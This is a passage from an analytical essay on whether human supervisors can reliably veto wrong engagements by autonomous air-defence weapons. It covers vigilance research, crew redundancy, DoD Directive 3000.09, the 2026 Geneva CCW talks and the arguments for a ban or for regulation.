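Military watches are much longer. American submarine crews, including sonar operators, stood six-hour watches on an 18-hour cycle until the mid-2010s, when the US Navy moved them to eight-hour watches on a 24-hour cycle so that they could sleep at the same time every day. Taken alone, the vigilance experiments would have supported shorter watches.

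The Navy's choice is defensible because lost sleep also harms detection. See cites studies in which inspectors missed more defects at night and airport screeners did worse on late-night and early-morning shifts. In another study, people went without sleep for 60 hours, and their ability to tell signals from non-signals dropped fastest during their usual sleeping hours. A good schedule should therefore allow both regular sleep and short spells at the screen. A crew can have both if its members stay on duty for eight hours but take turns at the console.

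An airport-style limit would be awkward for air defence because it would apply during a raid, when tracks arrive without interruption and a commander would least want to change supervisors. It would not apply on a quiet night.

### What a handover costs

Each change of supervisor risks losing information. On USS Gettysburg, the team that took over shortly before the shootdown did not know that the ship's IFF had failed. More frequent handovers make such omissions more likely, and each new supervisor needs time to learn what is in the air.

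A handover can cancel the benefit of a rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that a supervisor notices 85 per cent of wrong engagements in the first half-hour of a watch and 75 per cent after that. The supervisor normally recognises 60 per cent of those noticed as wrong, but only 30 per cent just after a handover, before learning the situation. A supervisor who has just taken over would then catch about 26 per cent of wrong engagements, while one who stayed on past the first half-hour would catch 45 per cent.

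| Time needed to learn the situation | Errors noticed and recognised, half-hour spells | Errors noticed and recognised, two-hour watches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 47% | 45% |
| 10 minutes | 43% | 44% |

Half-hour spells are better only if a new supervisor can learn the situation in less than about seven minutes. A force could shorten that time by having the incoming supervisor sit beside the outgoing one before taking over. It could also stagger the changes at a station with two operators, so that someone who knows the situation is always present. If two people trade places and both stay in the room, they lose much less information than when one whole shift replaces another.

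Rotation also requires more operators. Each console seat must be staffed 168 hours a week. If operators work 12 hours a day, six days a week, all of it at the console, a two-seat station needs between four and five operators. If they spend half of each shift on other work, it needs more than nine. For the 60 or so Patriot batteries deployed in 2003, the total would rise from 280 operators to 560. Some could be existing staff with other jobs, but they would all need training as supervisors.

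That is a serious obstacle over a long campaign. Hawley already doubted that Patriot operators stayed in their jobs long enough to become proficient. Spreading the same practice time over twice as many people could leave each supervisor better rested but less able to recognise a false label, the step that failed in both Patriot shootdowns.

A crew without enough relief can use caffeine to delay the decline in vigilance. In a three-hour simulated sentry task that See describes, a 200-milligram dose kept soldiers from becoming slower to detect targets and reduced their errors in telling friend from foe. Caffeine cannot replace sleep over several weeks, but it is one of the few measures with evidence of helping people recognise targets as well as notice them.

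### Why two observers are not twice as safe

If two observers each miss 30 per cent of wrong engagements, and a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the same calculation and adds that a third independent observer would raise detection from 91 to 97.3 per cent. But she warns that people who check the same thing are rarely independent.

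If p is the miss rate of each observer and r is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p at 30 per cent, this becomes 0.09 + 0.21r. When the correlation r is 0, the observers miss engagements independently, and when it is 1, they always miss the same ones.

| Correlation between misses | Wrong engagements that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
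| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second observer catches only about a third of the engagements the first misses, rather than 70 per cent.

Two observers' failures are likely to be more correlated at some steps of a veto than at others. Their attention will often drift at different moments, so a second observer should help the crew notice engagements. But if both have had the same training and read the same false label on the same display, they are likely to both accept it, much as two Patriot batteries and a command centre agreed on a false missile before the F/A-18 shootdown.

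Adding an observer also changes how often the crew stops correct shots. Suppose one shot in 100 is wrong, and each observer independently stops 70 per cent of wrong shots and 5 per cent of correct ones.

| Who can stop a shot | Wrong shots stopped | Correct shots stopped | Share of vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observer | 70% | 5% | 12% |
| Either of two observers | 91% | 9.75% | 9% |
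| Two observers, only if both agree | 49% | 0.25% | 66% |

Research on factory inspection supports requiring two observers to agree. A 1986 study by Drury and colleagues, described by See, compared five ways of using two inspectors. The inspectors best distinguished good items from defective ones when both examined every item and the factory rejected only those that both had rejected.

A weapon crew has less time than a factory. If each observer has a 67 per cent chance of deciding within a 15-second window, as the alert supervisor did in the earlier example, there is a 45 per cent chance that both will decide in time and an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. Requiring both observers to agree therefore suits slow decisions about doubtful targets. When the window is short, letting either observer stop a shot works better, if commanders accept more false stops.

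### Experiments with pairs and teams

Experiments confirm that a second observer can increase detection. See describes a 48-minute visual task that Wiener ran in 1964 with one, two or three people. Team members sat side by side and shared one response switch. Within about five minutes, every team had settled on having everyone watch and point out signals to whoever held the switch.

Two people detected more signals than one person did, but three sitting together did no better than two. The teams also detected fewer than independent observers would have. Wiener also put three people in separate booths, each able to respond separately, and counted a signal as detected if any of them reported it. They outperformed the three who sat together. The experiment doesn't show whether conversation, the shared switch or reduced effort held back the teams, but it suggests that each observer should have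 their own way to respond.

In a 2011 study by Garcia and colleagues, people monitored a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes to spot drones on a collision course. They worked either alone or in pairs, with a divider between partners, who responded separately. The pairs found 25 per cent more targets on average. If a lone observer detected 70 per cent, that increase would bring a pair to 87.5 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17 between the two observers' misses. Brain recordings suggested that people in pairs also worked harder than those alone.

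Neither experiment had people supervise automation. In *Automation*, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in a simulated cockpit. An automated aid announced most events, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction six other times. The students knew that the other instruments were always accurate.

In each pair, only the pilot pressed buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems to imitate other cockpit work. Across the whole experiment, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number.

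Groups of that size would have had about an 80 per cent chance of showing a drop of one missed event in six. Two fully independent observers should have cut misses by about 1.3, so the result counts strongly against full independence, though it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

Skitka also tried ordering students to verify every instruction and adding the word "Verify" to the screen, but neither had a significant effect. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events. A short lesson about how people over-trust machines could therefore help a crew more than a second person who is busy with something else.

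### When sharing a task reduces effort

A second observer may fail to help because each person leaves more of the checking to the other, a reduction in effort that psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, point out that Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, did not record how much each crew member monitored, so the crew comparison could not show whether social loafing had occurred.

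They therefore recorded every check in a simulated chemical plant. For 48 minutes, thirty-six people ran three tasks at once, one of which was to check an automated system's decisions. Some were solely responsible for the checks, while others believed they shared them with a partner whose screen they could not see. All 144 decisions to be checked were correct.

People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average. Those who shared the task checked 85 each. Together, the two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone.

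If both partners had kept checking 112 decisions each, chosen independently, they would have covered about 137 together. At 85 each, they would have covered about 120. The pairs actually covered 125, which is close to the second figure, so they seem to have lost most of the expected benefit because each person checked fewer decisions, not because both skipped the same ones. The difference between the groups also grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and those sharing the task checked slightly less.

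*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether pairs who share the monitoring of an automated system miss real failures. In two experiments, each member of a pair found 25 per cent fewer failures on average than people working alone, and together the pairs did no better than individuals. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better. An earlier paper by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found that people who shared the task without individual feedback checked less and missed more surprise failures.

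Individual feedback is harder to give to a weapon crew, whose members may see no wrong engagement in a year. Commanders could instead record which data each person opened before a shot, in exercises and on real watches.

A record of checks can look good even when attention is poor. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. The images stayed blurred except where the student moved a small square. Some students worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked first. When the robot missed five defects near the end, students working after it found 3.3 of them on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Yet the students working after the robot had uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard.

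A lone weapon supervisor is in a similar position to the students who followed the robot, because the machine has already inspected the track and labelled it. A second person who sees the same label adds a third check, but that check depends on the machine's.

Adding still more people doesn't solve the problem either. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by political scientist Scott Sagan in which each new crew member makes the others about 15 per cent less reliable. Crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

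### What makes a check independent

Hiding the first result can make a second check more independent. Cymek tested this with images designed to resemble mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort. These pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors searched for less time and raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

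A weapon crew could use the same method by having one operator judge a track from its height, speed and route before seeing the label the weapon gives it. There would rarely be time for this once an engagement had begun, but an operator could do it routinely as tracks appeared. The crew would then have a human opinion to compare with any later missile symbol.

Hiding the label achieves little if the underlying data are wrong. Separate data, such as a list of returning flights or a link to another kind of sensor, would give the second observer a chance to detect an error in the first observer's display. In the earlier example based on the Tornado, the crew had a 10 per cent chance of recognising the error, and the veto worked 8.6 per cent of the time. If a second observer looked at the same display, and their failures to recognise the error had a correlation of 0.9 with the crew's, the veto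 would work about 9.3 per cent of the time. If the second observer had independent flight information and a 50 per cent chance of recognising the error, the veto would work about 47 per cent of the time.

The second observer also needs a separate task, such as looking only for reasons to stop the engagement while the other operator runs it. Skitka's co-pilots had a separate task, but it was arithmetic, which took time away from checking. Dividing the work can also lead people to stop sharing what they know. In a 1995 experiment that See describes, 20 four-person teams spent two three-hour sessions deciding how to respond to aircraft near a carrier, with each member watching different features. In the team that did worst, all the text messages had become social about halfway through a session. That was only one team, but it shows that separate roles do not guarantee useful discussion.

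An independent observer must also be able to challenge a superior. In interview studies cited by Cymek, health workers who double-checked medicine doses tended to defer to authority and neglected the check under time pressure. Military crews face the same two pressures, and investigators blamed the Gettysburg shootdown partly on a lack of forceful backup. A junior operator with a separate stop key could block a launch without persuading the commander. But the crew would also stop more correct shots, as it does whenever either observer can veto.

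One compromise is to let the junior operator pause a shot for a few seconds, rather than cancel it, while the commander decides. Weapon Safe already makes a Patriot crew consent before the system engages a track. A pause used only when the operator has doubts would delay fewer shots than Weapon Safe, though even a few seconds may be too long when a missile is close. Separate data would help the crew recognise a wrong shot, and the authority to pause would help them decide to stop it.

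### High-reliability organisations

Hawley thinks the safe use of autonomous weapons depends on the whole organisation as well as the people at the console. He borrows the term "high-reliability organisations" from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who use it for organisations that consistently perform well in complex and unpredictable conditions. His examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their members have an attitude he calls "intelligent wariness", which means they pay close attention to detail and try to catch small errors before these lead to something worse.

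In 2017 Hawley judged that Patriot units had not met this standard in 2003 and still did not. Before the war, their training focused on certifying crews for the unit's operational rotation and did too little to develop their skill. A unit could therefore fill its watch schedule with certified operators who had never practised a difficult case. Hawley wanted crews to train on such cases. This training would mainly improve recognition, and perhaps also the willingness to stop a shot. It would help less with noticing, because, as he concedes, people find it hard to stay wary all the time.

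The remedy may also conflict with how an army manages its people. Hawley notes that several high-reliability organisations had to build separate subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations. For Patriot, this might mean keeping operators in the same post for years while the rest of the Army moves soldiers to new ones.

His case rests on long experience, not on a measured comparison. Air traffic controllers and flight-deck crews handle real traffic every day, so they get constant practice and quickly see their mistakes. A Patriot battery may wait months for one engagement, and copying another organisation's attitudes would not give it that practice or feedback. High reliability in one operation may also not spread to neighbouring ones. Gettysburg, for example, was escorting an aircraft carrier when it shot down one of the carrier's jets.

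Safety analysts often recommend human redundancy for high-reliability organisations, but experiments by Cymek and colleagues cast doubt on that advice when people share the same check. Hawley's argument depends more on expertise than on the number of observers. He also considers errors like those of 2003 to be "normal accidents", Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when the parts of a complex system interact in unexpected ways. On that view, a better organisation would have fewer such accidents but could not eliminate them.

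The Army could test part of Hawley's case without reorganising every battery. It could keep some crews together for two extra years, give them regular practice with plausible false labels, and compare them in a simulator with crews on the usual posting cycle. It would need to give some of the crews on the usual cycle the same practice, to separate the effect of experience from that of training.

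## What military policy and international talks require of the supervisor

American policy requires the armed services to test the weapon and train its operators, but it does not set a minimum share of wrong engagements that a supervisor must stop. An armed force can measure that share in a simulator. The text that government experts agreed on in Geneva in September 2026 also appears to set no minimum, and it is not binding.

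### The American standard of judgement

The US Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the Department's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, and the January 2023 revision kept it. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the policy.

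A military can meet this standard without giving anyone a veto. A commander who expects a missile raid and orders a battery into automatic mode has exercised judgement over the use of force, even if nobody examines the individual shots. Kahn writes that the United States chose the wording to cover every kind of military system that might use AI and to keep people responsible for what autonomous weapons do. But a military can hold someone responsible for a shot that they had no realistic chance of stopping.

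The directive's more specific requirements relate more closely to the supervisor's job. The services must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also train operators and commanders to understand what the system can and cannot do.

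Performing these duties properly might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, but a service can perform all of them without learning how many errors its crews catch. Realistic tests usually include a crew and can expose its mistakes, as the Army's 2006 Patriot tests did, but the directive has no pass mark for crews, so each service decides how many mistakes are too many.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised defences against time-critical or saturation attacks, such as the Phalanx naval gun. The exemption is understandable because such weapons have been in service for decades, but it depends partly on an operator who can intervene. These weapons often combine long, quiet watches with very short engagement windows, so the policy relies on a supervisor in the conditions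 where a veto is least likely to work.

The directive also leaves unclear how quickly the supervisor must act, because it does not define the "unacceptable levels of damage" that a veto is meant to prevent. If the loss of one friendly jet is unacceptable, the supervisor has to stop the first wrong shot. If the aim is only to keep a faulty weapon from firing repeatedly, the supervisor can wait until the first mistake is obvious, which is much easier.

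A newer version may already have replaced the 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense until 3 September to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS. Just Security described the update as still pending in July.

Pentagon projects do not always follow the department's existing guidance on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 projects that the Pentagon is building with AI. It asked about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is separate from the directive and encourages real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would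 continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

Ten projects are too few to represent the whole Pentagon, and some were at an early stage. But even if every project complied fully with the memo, we still wouldn't know how well supervisors perform, because the memo concerns monitoring of the technology. Measuring how many errors a supervisor caught requires a record of both the machine's faults and what the supervisor did about each one.

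### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from campaigners rather than armed forces. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm from weapons, brought it into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. The group started from the premise that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Its second premise was that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

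The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out that second case. Even if the Patriot crew themselves approved the shot at the Tornado, Article 36 could argue that the crew lacked meaningful control because they did not know what they were shooting at. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, similarly regards automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control.

The phrase has no agreed test, however, and some states dislike what it might commit them to. "Control" can suggest that a person must direct the weapon throughout an attack. Kahn argues that armed forces have not generally required this when they delegate tasks to machines, and that such control can add to the load on people under stress and make accidents more likely. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

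Negotiators in Geneva gradually moved to other wording, and by 2025 they were discussing "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether people could exercise this judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If they can, a supervisor may not need to do anything once the weapon is switched on. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

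In comments on a late draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American and Turkish delegations later referred to "control and human judgment", in which "human" may apply only to "judgment". A state could then argue that an automatic limit, such as a boundary the weapon cannot cross, counts as control. Such a limit may be a good safeguard, but it does not help a supervisor recognise a wrong target inside the boundary.

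### The text agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Their Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026.

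The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a meeting the following week. According to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said it included a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

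The description appears to include weapons with a human on the loop. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates before the group adopted its report that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for. On that reading, Patriot would probably fit the description because it has an automatic mode, perhaps even while its crew is approving every shot. The American directive would probably class it as semi-autonomous in that case.

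The text's requirements for a Patriot supervisor are less clear. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Italy's delegate told the September meeting that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly".

Negotiators had considered a stricter clause requiring that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that a person could hardly intervene meaningfully in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. The objection is fair for a ship's last-resort gun but much weaker for a loitering munition, which can circle while someone checks its target. A rule could require that a person be able to veto an attack when there is time, and set stricter limits on targets when there is not.

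Late in the talks, the chair also weakened a provision on understanding the weapon. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, records his explanation that understanding is difficult to ensure. The revised draft therefore aimed to ensure only that the weapon "can be understood", and his summary of the final report used similar words about its use and expected effects. A manufacturer might meet this requirement by showing that experts can follow the system's logic, without testing whether a tired operator understands it during a raid.

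The testing provisions also seem to be mainly about the machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, described the July draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions and for the weapon to identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably. A reliable weapon makes fewer mistakes, but, as the experiments on complacency found, people may catch a smaller share of those that remain. France later listed the technical details of testing among the subjects that still needed work.

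Earlier drafts also dealt with automation bias and the power to stop the weapon. Kahn noted in November 2025 that both the draft and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy referred to automation bias. The United States launched the non-binding declaration in 2023, and under it states should train personnel in ways that reduce the risk. Human Rights Watch wanted negotiators to keep the draft's measures on being able to deactivate the weapon and ensuring that only a human could change its targets and mission.

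Negotiators appear to have dropped at least one of these provisions. France reported that the agreed text lacked limits on a system changing its own mission. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair's summary did not mention automation bias, operator training or deactivation, so it does not show whether those provisions survived.

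Whatever wording survived, the Geneva text ties control and human judgement to compliance with the law of war. That law protects civilians and people who can no longer fight, such as the wounded, but it does not ordinarily protect pilots from mistakes by their own side. A state could therefore meet the Geneva standard and its crews could still shoot down friendly jets, as in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases. The American directive is broader in this respect because it also aims to prevent unintended engagements.

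The table compares these provisions with the four steps of a veto. Its Geneva column includes draft provisions, which may differ from those in the final report.

| Step | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Geneva talks | What a force would still need to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the engagement | Interface shows the system's status | General requirement of control and human judgement | Share of engagements that supervisors notice late in a quiet watch |
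| Recognise it as wrong | Training on the system's limits and an understandable interface | Use and effects that people can understand; drafts also mentioned automation bias | Share of plausible false labels that crews reject |
| Decide in time | Ability to intervene before "unacceptable" damage | Proposed ability to act on judgement throughout operation, which met resistance | Crews' decision times compared with the engagement window |
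| Have the stop take effect | Clear procedures for deactivation | Ability to deactivate the weapon, in a draft | Share of stop orders that halt the engagement |

A force could measure the whole veto with fairly little simulator time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its crews stop at least 90 per cent of wrong engagements, it would need 29 successes in 29 independent trials, or 45 in 46. With one false label hidden in each eight-hour simulator watch, 29 trials would take 232 hours. The force would also have to count the correct shots that crews blocked, because a crew that stopped everything would otherwise pass.

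### Two more years of talks

At their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the news channel Anews. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

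Supporters of a treaty had asked for more. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text. By its count, more than 95 supported a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Those 163 states did not necessarily agree on what the instrument should contain, and under the CCW's consensus rule no majority could overcome an objection.

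The United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to a second report by Anews. In September, Russia had said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, while the United States had praised the experts' work on human judgement and asked for several years to clarify how existing law applies and what states should do to comply with it. The American position leaves more room for standards on testing supervisors, though the delegation did not propose any.

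The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A supervisor would then not have to judge whether a civilian bus that had carried soldiers was still a lawful target. This limit would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had labelled the jet as a missile.

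The experts could learn more about supervisors before they make their recommendation in 2028. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to these weapons, and India wants a forum to compare national practices. Neither proposal mentions crew performance, but a state could use such an exchange to report how often its trained crews stopped wrong engagements in a simulator, how long they took, and how many correct shots they blocked.

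## Whether vigilance limits justify a ban or regulation

Even if states shared figures on how often their crews stop wrong engagements, they could disagree about how to respond to a low rate. One state might want to prohibit the weapon, another to change the supervisor's job, and a third to remove the supervisor.

The argument for prohibition has four steps:

1. An armed force may use a weapon only if people control its use of force.
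2. When a weapon selects and fires at targets by itself, a supervisor's veto provides that control.
3. People cannot reliably exercise the veto.
4. These weapons therefore lack the control they need, and states should prohibit them.

Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument. According to Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, it wants people to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations" and holds that only a ban can guarantee this. Wood rejects that conclusion. The fourth step follows only if a veto is the only form of control available. If people can control the weapon another way, an unreliable veto is a reason to use that instead.

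### Sharkey's levels of control

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield has made the most detailed psychological case against relying on a veto. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he proposed classifying weapons by how a person supervises them rather than by how autonomous they are. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he applied five levels of supervision to the Geneva talks on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which he chaired.

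| Level | What the person and the program do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
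| 5 | The program selects and attacks a target with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 4, which is on-the-loop control, because of how people think under time pressure. He distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from fast, automatic reasoning, in which people suppress doubt, favour whatever a computer suggests, ignore missing evidence and invent explanations. For example, someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. A supervisor with only a few seconds has time only for automatic reasoning. Sharkey adds that an attack which goes ahead unless someone intervenes undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

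None of these reasons depends on a decline in vigilance, so they apply equally to a supervisor who has just come on duty. Vigilance research supports a different objection, which applies even when the supervisor has plenty of time to veto. One of Sharkey's conditions for control is "active cognitive participation in the attack", and a person who has watched a quiet screen for hours may not be participating in this way. Together, the two objections cover more weapons than either does alone, but neither applies well to a loitering munition on a short mission that marks its target and circles for two minutes while an operator checks the target.

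Sharkey's main example is also weaker than he suggests. He blames the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 on crews having to veto quickly, but the crew that shot down one of the aircraft, a Tornado, may have had about a minute, and may have approved the shot rather than failed to veto it.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 can be a claim about law or about morality. McFarland writes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that the law of war does not explicitly require any particular type or degree of human intervention. People must be able to intervene enough to meet their existing legal duties, such as calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. A commander might meet that duty without watching each shot when sending a weapon against warships far out at sea, but probably not when sending it into a town.

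Some states and the Red Cross think the law requires at least a human on the loop, according to the Lieber Institute commentary. Their opponents reply that the law requires a competent and reasonable analysis, but does not require a human to perform it. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* reports that the Geneva experts adopted a principle in August 2018 that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. That principle does not settle whether a human must be on the loop, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon without being able to stop each shot.

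The moral version of the premise is stronger, but it doesn't depend on evidence about vigilance. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a human should "decide afresh" each time force might be used, even if a machine would be more accurate. Giving a supervisor a veto would presumably not satisfy him, even if the supervisor never missed anything, because letting a machine proceed is not the same as deciding to use force. Heller replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that a weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so those people have already decided to kill.

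Premise 2 is true of only some weapons. American policy relies partly on a supervisor when it exempts defences such as the Phalanx naval gun from senior review. But nobody supervises an anti-tank mine once it is laid, or many homing missiles after launch. Evidence that supervisors stop paying attention does not count against a weapon that nobody was meant to supervise. A ban based only on unreliable vetoes could even encourage manufacturers to remove the stop key, because the ban would then no longer cover the weapon.

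Opponents of unsupervised weapons therefore have to argue directly that control before launch is not enough. The campaigners who popularised "meaningful human control" did not initially settle this question. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) left open how far a person could be from an act, in distance or time, and still control it.

Premise 3 has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence supports it more strongly for some weapons than for others. In the earlier example, an alert supervisor vetoed successfully 14 per cent of the time with a nine-second window and 51 per cent with a minute. If better training and displays raised the chance of noticing to 95 per cent and the chance of recognising an error to 90 per cent, a veto would still succeed only about 23 per cent of the time with nine seconds, but about 81 per cent with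 two minutes. For a weapon with a long window, a poor result is therefore a reason to improve training and equipment before concluding that people cannot supervise it.

Some of the best evidence for premise 3 concerns biased judgment rather than vigilance. Heller describes a 1993 study by Bruce Perrin and colleagues in which naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers neglected how common each kind of threat was and how reliable their sources were, and they gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers had the same biases as trainees. Because the officers were actively weighing evidence rather than waiting through a quiet watch, shorter watches would probably not have reduced these biases.

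Vigilance limits strongly support the claim that a veto does not amount to control when a weapon's supervisor has only a few seconds to use it. The argument is weakest for weapons that give the supervisor a long time to intervene. Even where the veto fails, the case for a ban also depends on the claim that no other arrangement would work.

### Requiring approval

The simplest alternative is to make the weapon wait for approval. A distracted supervisor would then block a shot instead of allowing it, which is usually the safer mistake when the attack can wait. The operator only has to authorise the target, not steer the weapon, so the delay may do little harm.

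In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. The group argues that the rule would make human approval the default and force the military to justify exceptions.

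The proposal leaves unclear whether the weapon fires or keeps waiting if nobody responds within five seconds. The rule requires human approval only if the weapon keeps waiting; otherwise, it guarantees only a short opportunity to veto the attack.

Five seconds is also very little time. The group bases the figure partly on Lu's motorway experiment, in which people's understanding of the cars' positions kept improving for at least seven seconds. An alert supervisor would decide within five seconds in only about 4 per cent of cases, given the decision times assumed earlier. The group calls five seconds a lower bound and says supervisors also need training and better displays. But the exclusion for time-critical defences would apply to many of the weapons whose crews sit through long, quiet watches.

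Approval can become as routine as supervision, which is why Sharkey rejects level 3 as well as level 4. He cites Cummings's Tomahawk research, in which operators became significantly less accurate when they had to approve a computer's recommendation and the recommendation was wrong. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target that Lavender recommended were also formally in the loop. Wood similarly objects that people who defer to software that recommends targets hand over their judgement, even though they make every final choice. He thinks this can do at least as much harm as an autonomous weapon.

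Requiring human approval still prevents attacks on targets that nobody has looked at, even if people often approve targets the machine has mislabeled. Approval would help most if people had to judge a target themselves before seeing the machine's label, which would bring level 3 closer to level 1.

### Setting limits before launch

A commander can also control a weapon without depending on anyone staying alert, by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long.

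Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules under which the required human control would depend on the circumstances. The "if" part would describe the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task. The "then" part would set the kind of control legally required, based on a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels. Such a rule might allow a naval gun to fire at missiles on the open sea with only a human veto, but require a person to choose each target in a town.

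Wood argues that people can control even a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. The commander can also set it to switch off after an hour, or to attack only when several sensors agree.

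On this view, people exercise control in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where they set the rules, and not in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. Wood says a weapon used this way extends the commander's will.

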